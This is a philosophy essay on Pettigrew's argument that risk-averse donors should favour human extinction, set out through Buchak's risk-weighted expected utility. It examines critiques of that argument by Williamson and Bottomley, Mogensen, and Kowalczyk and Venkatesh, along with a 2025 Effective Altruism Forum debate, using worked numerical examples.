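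The same limit appears in one of Pettigrew's own tests. He supposes that both charities also improve whatever future there is, which in effect doubles the chance of the happy future and divides the chance of the miserable one by a number n. At k = 1.7 the Quiet End Foundation stays ahead until n is nearly 5, and at k = 2 it is still ahead at n = 9. He concludes that a donor with k = 2 would need a very dramatic rebalancing to favour the Happy Future Fund. The same approximation reproduces his figure for k = 1.7, but it also shows the foundation's lead ending just before n = 10 at k = 2, and at about n = 11 even at k = 10.

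Raising the value of the happy future avoids Pettigrew's conclusion only if risk aversion is mild. To break even, the happy future would have to be about 2.9 times as valuable at k = 1.5 and 9 times as valuable at k = 1.6, slightly more than Pettigrew estimates. At k = 2 it would have to be some 900 times as valuable.

Assigning a higher value to the mediocre future would do more. Pettigrew gives it 10^11 units, so if it lasts the full billion years with ten billion people, an average year of life in it is worth one hundred-millionth of a year in the happy future. That seems very low, even for a mediocre life. If the mediocre future were worth seven times as much, the Happy Future Fund would win at k = 1.5. At eleven times as much, the Fund would win at every k up to about 9.

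### Betweenness

These results depend on Pettigrew's numbers and don't show that Buchak's rule is wrong. Williamson and Bottomley argue against the rule itself in *Rational risk-aversion* (2024, published online in 2023). They agree with Buchak that expected utility theory forbids some reasonable preferences, but object that her theory violates an axiom called Betweenness. This axiom requires that if you are indifferent between two options, you are also indifferent between either one and a random choice between them.

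Sheila can illustrate the violation. If her k is 2, an even chance of 100 species is worth exactly 25 certain ones. Now suppose a coin toss decides whether she gets the certain 25 or the gamble. She then has a one-in-four chance of seeing nothing, an even chance of 25 species and a one-in-four chance of 100. Under REU this is worth

0.75^2 × 25 + 0.25^2 × 75 = 18.75

Sheila would therefore give up six species to avoid a coin toss between two options she likes equally. Buchak's defender can reply that the toss matters because it takes away the guarantee of 25. But whichever way the coin lands, Sheila gets something she considers worth 25, which makes her reluctance hard to justify.

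Pettigrew's model contains a violation too, though he doesn't discuss it. A donor with k = 1.4 prefers extinction to survival but would donate to make survival more likely. If humanity were certain to avoid extinction and faced the other three futures in their usual proportions, she would value its prospects at about minus 300 billion units, which is worse than certain extinction. Yet with extinction at its present 1%, she would count a donation to the Happy Future Fund as a gain of about 1.4 million units. This happens only when k is between about 1.38 and 1.41, so it doesn't explain Pettigrew's result at 1.5.

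### Weighted-linear utility

Williamson and Bottomley propose a new interpretation of an existing rule, weighted-linear utility theory. In its standard form, the value of an option is

(p1 × w1 × u1 + p2 × w2 × u2 + …) ÷ (p1 × w1 + p2 × w2 + …)

The weight w depends on how good the outcome is, whereas in Buchak's theory it depends on the outcome's rank and on the probabilities. Cautious people give larger weights to worse outcomes. If all the weights are equal, the formula reduces to expected utility.

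If seeing no species has three times the weight of seeing 100, Sheila now values an even chance of each at 25 species. A coin toss between that gamble and a certain 25 species is then also worth 25, whatever weight she gives to seeing 25.

The new rule has its own drawback, as Marcus Davis and Peter Wildeford explain for Rethink Priorities, an organisation that researches how to do the most good. The rule violates homotheticity, the principle that mixing two equally good options with the same chance of the worst outcome leaves them equally good. Suppose Sheila's weights are 3 for no species, 1.5 for 25 and 1 for 100. If she faces an even chance of getting nothing whichever option she picks, the 25 species are worth 8.3 and the gamble is worth 10. Expected utility theory satisfies both homotheticity and Betweenness. Davis and Wildeford doubt that there is a decisive argument for any one of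 these theories over the rest, and they plan to use several of the theories.

Williamson and Bottomley also want a theory that lets caution depend on the stakes. They say that under expected utility theory and Buchak's theory, risk has to matter in the same way whether someone is gambling for loose change or for millions of dollars. Pettigrew's use of Sheila relies on this uniformity, because he moves from a moderate attitude to risk in birdwatching to what the same attitude implies for a billion years of human history. If caution can vary with the stakes, he has to argue about humanity's future separately.

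### Weighted-linear utility and the four futures

The abstract of Williamson and Bottomley's paper names Buchak's theory as a target but doesn't mention Pettigrew or extinction. The separate calculation below applies their rule to Pettigrew's model.

Because the rule respects Betweenness, the donor has only one thing to decide: whether survival, with the three futures it might bring, is better than extinction. Extinction is worth almost nothing on Pettigrew's scale, so survival is worse roughly when

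w(miserable) × 10^12 > w(happy) × 10^14 + w(mediocre) × 10^11

The Quiet End Foundation can therefore still win, but only if the donor weights the miserable future roughly 100 times as heavily as the happy one. The ratio has to be somewhat higher if she gives the happy future much less weight than the mediocre one. At a ratio of 100, she would only just accept odds of 100 to 1 in favour of the happy future if the alternative were non-existence. Someone who dreads extreme suffering might well feel that way.

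It is far from moderate caution, though. In a simple gamble between only the happy and miserable futures, a follower of Buchak's rule with k = 1.5 would prefer the gamble to non-existence if the happy future had at least a 63% chance (odds of about 1.7 to 1). In Pettigrew's model the same person demands about 240 to 1, because the rule steeply discounts the happy future when it is unlikely. A weighted-linear chooser who accepts 1.7 to 1 in the simple gamble also has a ratio of 1.7 in the model, and so supports the Happy Future Fund by a wide margin.

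Replacing Buchak's rule thus weakens Pettigrew's argument considerably. He could still reach his conclusion for some donors, but he would have to show that they are extremely cautious about humanity's future in particular.

### What a cautious donor insures against

Others have applied these rules to charitable giving and reached different conclusions about extinction. Buchak compares three programmes with the same expected benefit. A steady programme is almost certain to do a little good, "existential insurance" makes a terrible event less likely, and an "existential lottery" makes a wonderful event more likely. She shows that risk-averse people should rank the insurance first and the lottery last.

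In her example, the terrible event is worth −100, the wonderful one 100 and the ordinary outcome 0, and each programme adds one unit of expected utility. If each extreme event starts with a 5% chance and k is 1.5 (these two figures are not hers), the insurance is worth 1.47 units, the steady programme 1.02 and the lottery 0.35.

Buchak counts campaigns against nuclear weapons and precautions against pandemics as insurance. In Pettigrew's model, the Happy Future Fund is closer to a lottery ticket, because most of its expected benefit comes from a slightly better chance of the best future. It also makes the worst future more likely. Buchak and Pettigrew can agree about the decision rule and still disagree about the Fund, depending on whether they think the event to insure against is extinction or lasting misery. Buchak says that her classification depends on a particular theory of the good.

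The same choice shapes Rethink Priorities' *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?* (2023), by Laura Duffy. She applied REU to combinations of three bad possibilities: that hens are suffering immensely, that shrimp are, and that an existential catastrophe destroys the value of the future. One of her hypothetical projects aims to reduce existential risk, with effects lasting 10,000 to 100,000 years, but it has a low chance of success and might backfire. With moderate risk aversion, it still produced at least 10,000 risk-weighted units of value per $1,000, provided the donor was not also averse to uncertain probabilities. Duffy suggested that later versions might include the risk of future suffering, which Pettigrew's result depends on.

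With weighted-linear utility and moderate risk aversion, the same project scored below −100,000 units. But here Duffy applied the rule to the difference a donation makes, and the project scored badly because it would probably achieve nothing and might cause a catastrophe. A donor could accept that result and still think humanity's survival is well worth having.

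## The papers of 2024: choosing for future people, and whether extinction would reduce the risk

Pettigrew concludes that risk-averse donors should prefer extinction, and that everyone else should too, because they ought to choose cautiously on other people's behalf. Alejandro had already denied on the Forum that utilitarians have this duty of caution. Two papers from 2024 examine the duty more closely. One also addresses whether hastening extinction is a sensible way to avoid a miserable future, a question that matters even to donors who are themselves risk-averse.

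### Individual prospects and total welfare

Mogensen (2024), in *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future*, asks what it means to respect people's attitudes to risk when a choice affects many of them. A donor could add up everyone's welfare in each possible outcome and then apply one cautious risk function to the totals, as Pettigrew does. Or she could use each person's own risk function to work out how good the gamble is for them, and then add up the results. Both methods give the same answer for a fixed population of risk-neutral people who agree about the probabilities, but they can differ when people are risk-averse.

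Mogensen's example is a lottery with 100 tickets. Afryea and Beom-seok are equally rich, get the same welfare from money and have the same risk function, R(x) = x^2. Mogensen leaves the exact welfare values open, so suppose $1 million is worth 100 units and $5 million is worth 200.

| Ticket drawn | Gamble E | Gamble F | Total under either gamble |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–89 | Afryea 100, Beom-seok 0 | Afryea 100, Beom-seok 0 | 100 |
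| 90–99 | Afryea 200, Beom-seok 100 | Afryea 100, Beom-seok 200 | 300 |
| 100 | Afryea 0, Beom-seok 100 | Afryea 100, Beom-seok 0 | 100 |

Gamble F guarantees Afryea 100 units. Gamble E is worth 0.99^2 × 100 + 0.1^2 × 100 = 99.01 to her, so she prefers F. Beom-seok also prefers F, because its 10% chance of 200 units is worth 2 to him, while E's 11% chance of 100 is worth 1.21. But the total is the same under E and F whichever ticket comes up, so someone who looks only at totals must be indifferent between them, whatever their risk function.

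Mogensen thinks that respect for Afryea and Beom-seok requires F. Buchak had defended her principle for choosing on another person's behalf by saying that we shouldn't expose people to gambles they might refuse. This is close to T. M. Scanlon's contractualism, which requires that we can justify our actions to each person. But a strict preference for F conflicts with consequentialism, which holds that only the value of outcomes matters. On every ticket, E and F leave one person at each of the same two levels of welfare, so neither produces a better outcome. The conflict is awkward for Pettigrew because he aims his argument at total utilitarians, who are consequentialists.

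### When everyone prefers the other option

Pettigrew had considered a similar objection, based on ex ante Pareto, the principle that an option is better if everyone affected prefers it in prospect. In his example, Ann is risk-neutral and Bob has a k of 1.4. Option A gives Ann a coin toss between gaining 12 units and losing 8, and gives Bob nothing. Option B gives Ann one unit for certain and gives Bob the coin toss. Both prefer A, because the toss is worth 2 units to Ann and about −0.42 to Bob. But B produces one more unit in total whichever way the coin lands.

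Pettigrew replies that any plausible decision rule that ranks outcomes by total welfare will choose B, including the longtermist's own. He at first blamed the conflict on the difference between Ann's and Bob's attitudes to risk. The philosopher Jacob Nebel pointed out in a comment on the Forum that such cases arise even when everyone has the same attitude, as long as it isn't neutral, and Pettigrew amended his post. For example, if Mogensen's lottery were changed so that E gave each person an extra half unit on every ticket, Afryea and Beom-seok would both still prefer F, although E would be certain to produce one more unit in total than F.

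So longtermists can't use ex ante Pareto against Pettigrew without giving up their own rule. Mogensen accepts this, but objects that a principle meant to respect people's attitudes to risk can't also let the chooser override a preference that those attitudes lead them all to share.

Mogensen (2022) had already released a version of the argument as a working paper, and Pettigrew answered it in a June 2023 blog post, *Utilitarianism and risk*. He compares attitudes to risk with probabilities. Suppose Asa and Bea have the same evidence, but Asa thinks a stock index has a 50% chance of rising and Bea thinks it has a 25% chance. A gamble that produces five units if the index rises and nothing otherwise is better than a certain two units on Asa's probabilities but worse on Bea's. Utilitarianism doesn't settle whose probabilities to use. Pettigrew suggests choosing probabilities that we can justify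 to both of them, and choosing attitudes to risk in the same way.

On this view, we have to justify to people the risk function we use, not the decision that results. If Asa and Bea complain that they both wanted the other option, the chooser can reply that each was thinking of her own welfare, while the chooser had to consider the total. Pettigrew admits this is surprising but thinks it follows from allowing rational people to differ.

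Mogensen responds in the published paper that a consequentialist has no reason to defer to other people's risk attitudes. If the pursuit of good outcomes doesn't favour any particular risk function, nothing else does either for a consequentialist. A duty to defer must come from an ideal of respect, and he doubts that any attractive ideal would permit E. The chooser could tell Afryea and Beom-seok that E was among the best options according to their shared risk function. But E would be among the best options whatever risk function they shared, so this defence doesn't depend on their attitudes.

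Mogensen's point about deference seems right. If utilitarianism doesn't specify an attitude to risk, a donor may defer to other people's attitudes but isn't required to, and Pettigrew's argument for deference works only if she is required to. Mogensen's point doesn't affect Pettigrew's argument about donors who are themselves cautious.

### People who might never exist

Pettigrew could instead calculate each person's risk-weighted expected welfare and add up the results. Mogensen thinks this method fails for choices about the long-run future, because almost everyone affected might never exist. A person who doesn't exist in some outcome has no level of welfare there, so her risk-weighted expected welfare is undefined, and so is any sum that includes it. Pettigrew's own method avoids this problem because it adds up the welfare of whoever exists in each outcome before considering risk.

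Mogensen discusses three ways to rescue the method. One is to count only people who are certain to exist and leave everyone else to a more impersonal part of morality. He finds this perfectly reasonable, but it makes respect for attitudes to risk largely irrelevant to the far future.

We could also say that people who never exist have a welfare of zero. Mogensen finds this incredible, and compares it to saying that logic has a temperature. The assumption would also support Pettigrew's conclusion, although Mogensen doesn't make this point. Suppose that each possible person would live in only one of Pettigrew's four futures and has a k of 1.5. A donation to the Happy Future Fund then lowers the sum of their individual prospects by about 8.9 million units, the same as in his model. A more realistic version would be worse for the Fund, because any particular person is very unlikely to exist even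 if the future is happy, and this kind of risk aversion discounts tiny chances of happiness far more steeply than tiny chances of misery.

For each possible population, the most elaborate fix calculates every member's risk-weighted welfare on the assumption that this population exists, and adds up the results. It then applies the risk function again across the different populations. Mogensen rejects this fix using an example from Timothy Luke Williamson. The three states below are equally likely, and everyone has the risk function R(x) = x^2. A dash means that the person doesn't exist.

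| Person | State 1 | State 2 | State 3, gamble G | State 3, gamble H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Afryea | 4 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Beom-seok | – | 0 | 10 | 10 |
| Csaba | 0 | 0 | – | 1 |

G and H differ only in state 3, where Csaba has a life worth living under H and never exists under G. Under G every state has a different population, with totals of 4, 10 and 10, and the gamble is worth 4 + (2/3)^2 × 6 = 6.67. Under H, states 2 and 3 have the same population, so the method treats them as one possibility. Within that possibility, Afryea and Beom-seok each have an even chance of 10, worth 2.5 each, and Csaba has an even chance of 1, worth 0.25. The sum is 5.25, which makes H worth 4 + (2/3)^2 × 1.25 = 4.56, so the method ranks H below G because Csaba gets a life worth living.

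Mogensen says he knows of no way to combine people's prospects that both respects their attitudes to risk when the population is fixed and gives acceptable results when it varies, though he doesn't claim to have proved that none exists. He allows that respect for attitudes to risk might lead some people to favour extinction, but only those who reject consequentialism.

### Consent and the risk attitudes of future people

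Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, doubt that we need to consider other people's attitudes to risk. Their paper appeared in the same issue of *The Monist* as Pettigrew's article. If an attitude to risk is just someone's personal way of pursuing goals, they see little reason for others to adopt it, except when acting as that person's legal proxy or elected representative. If it reflects the person's interests, then, as in Mogensen's lottery, one policy is better for everybody, yet an impartial policymaker has no reason to prefer it. They think the best way to avoid this conflict is to deny that attitudes to risk reflect people's interests.

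Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also explain Pettigrew's roped climbers differently. Many people will agree that the leader should turn back, but the reason may be that she has a duty not to impose a significant risk of harm on people who haven't consented to it. This would also explain why a doctor may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a patient who has agreed to it, even without knowing how cautious the patient is. Pettigrew's rule seems to forbid the operation, since the patient might well be risk-averse. They claim only that such a duty would fit common intuitions better than giving extra weight to the cautious does, not that the duty exists.

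Future people can't consent, so a strict version of this duty might still count against creating them. But in Pettigrew's model, a donation to the Happy Future Fund raises the chance of the long miserable future by only about one in a trillion. The duty that Kowalczyk and Venkatesh describe covers significant risks, and the climbers' risk of a fall is much larger than that.

Deferring to future people raises a further problem, because our choices affect who will exist and how cautious they will be. This is a version of Parfit's non-identity problem. In a case called "Earlier or Later?", you can have a child in your turbulent twenties, who is equally likely to have a very happy or a very unhappy life and will grow up risk-averse. Or you can have a different child in your stable thirties, who will certainly have a satisfactory life and will grow up risk-seeking. If you defer to the attitude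 of whichever child you have, you should have had the other, because the first child's risk aversion favours the safer option of waiting and the second child's risk-seeking favours the gamble of having a child earlier.

An obvious remedy is to judge each option by the attitudes of the people who would exist if you chose it. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh test this with "City or Suburb?", in which your child has an even chance of a very happy or very unhappy life wherever you live. Life is slightly better in the suburb, but a child raised there will become cautious, while one raised in the city will come to enjoy risk.

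Suppose a life is worth 100 or −100 in the city and 101 or −99 in the suburb, and that k is 0.5 for the city child and 2 for the suburban child. The city is then worth about 41 and the suburb −49, so you should move to the city, even though your child would have the same odds of a slightly worse life there.

Pettigrew had partly anticipated the difficulty. He holds that if every possible population would reject a risk, we should reject it even though we don't know which population will exist. That would avoid the circle in "Earlier or Later?", where the two children disagree. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think this condition is unlikely to hold. Pettigrew's weighted average of risk functions makes it especially hard to meet, since a small risk-neutral minority can lead a population to favour the Happy Future Fund.

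### Better ways to avoid a miserable future

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's other main reply also applies to donors who are themselves risk-averse. Extinction is only one way to avoid a long miserable future, and a donor could instead work to prevent the causes of such a future, such as permanent totalitarianism. If both approaches reduce the chance of misery by the same amount, it is better to make the mediocre and happy futures more likely than to make extinction more likely, whatever the donor's attitude to risk.

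We can calculate the size of the advantage from Pettigrew's model, in which the Quiet End Foundation lowers the chance of misery by about one in a trillion. The last row below is for a charity that lowers it by the same amount but makes the mediocre future, rather than extinction, more likely.

| Donation | Gain under expected utility | Gain at k = 1.5 | Gain at k = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy Future Fund | +1,001 million | −8.9 million | −18.2 million |
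| Quiet End Foundation | −1,001 million | +8.9 million | +18.2 million |
| Reducing misery directly | +10.1 million | +15.2 million | +20.2 million |

At k = 1.5, the direct approach would still be better than the Quiet End Foundation if it achieved 60% of the same cut. At k = 2, it would need a little over 90%. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh leave open the empirical question of whether a donation can do this, but they expect direct work to be more feasible and also to help people alive today. Their reply doesn't restore the usual case for preventing extinction, since the Happy Future Fund is still the worst of the three for these cautious donors.

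Pettigrew's test of charities that also improve the future doesn't answer these replies. At k = 1.5, the Happy Future Fund needs only a small improvement to win, and more cautious donors need a larger one before they favour it. But Pettigrew assumes that both charities improve the future equally, so the test measures only whether, given that improvement, it is better to raise or lower the chance of extinction. He doesn't include a charity that spends all its money on improving the future.

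The test also assumes that a single donation at least doubles the chance of the happy future while changing the chance of extinction by only one in 100,000. With k at 1.7 and the chance of misery halved, the improvement is worth about 920 billion units and the change in extinction risk about 5 million. On those assumptions, a cautious donor should care far more about how much a charity improves the future than about whether it raises or lowers the risk of extinction.

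Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also doubt that the Quiet End Foundation could exist. Most people want children, so they think a peaceful and voluntary end is unlikely, and any realistic route to extinction would be violent or catastrophic. Attempts that failed to kill everyone could leave the survivors with a worse world and less ability to cooperate, which would make a long miserable future more likely. In Pettigrew's model, raising the chance of misery by about six in ten trillion would cancel the foundation's whole benefit at k = 1.5, and at k = 2 the figure is about nine in ten trillion.

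This does not overturn Pettigrew's ranking of the imaginary charities he describes. Kowalczyk and Venkatesh accept that extinction sooner might be better than later if those were the only options. They also find a problem with risk-weighted expected utility itself. In a case with two planets, a moderately risk-averse chooser prefers humanity to die out now, although waiting might let humanity prevent the same unacceptable gamble on the other planet.

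### The Forum's debate of 2025

In March 2025 the Effective Altruism Forum held a debate on whether it is better to reduce the chance of extinction or to improve the futures in which we survive. Tremlett (2025) hosted a written discussion, *Existential Choices Symposium with Will MacAskill and other special guests*, that touched on Pettigrew's premises but did not address his argument.

MacAskill imagined a choice between a flourishing civilisation that never leaves the solar system and a gamble with a 10% chance of a civilisation 20 times the size and a 90% chance of extinction. The gamble has twice the expected value, but he thought choosing it would be problematic. A follower of Buchak's rule would also refuse it if k were above 1.3. In this example, however, extinction is the worst outcome, so a risk-averse person would choose survival. MacAskill also considered views on which extra value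 counts for less as the total grows, but he found those very problematic too.

Tyler John, a grantmaker and AI researcher, gave low priority to preventing vast suffering because he expects it to be a very small part of what our descendants choose to create. He was less sure about the extremes, since maximal suffering seemed to him much worse than maximal pleasure seemed good. That intuition would strengthen Pettigrew's argument, because Pettigrew assumes that the long miserable future is only as bad as the long happy one is good.

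Michael St Jules, an independent researcher, asked whether people who dislike long odds of making a difference should try to influence future values instead of preventing extinction. A small, lasting change in values seemed to him more achievable than personally preventing extinction. But his reasoning relies on caution about one's own effect, which Pettigrew's argument doesn't involve.

Some voters in the debate's general *Discussion Thread* thought that the future would be bad on average. Pettigrew doesn't assume this, and if it were true, his conclusion wouldn't need risk aversion. When asked why they didn't then try to raise the risk of extinction, one of these voters answered that it would be hard to do without breaking good rules, such as those against lying and killing. Another participant replied that persuading people to stop working to prevent extinction wouldn't break any such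 rule.
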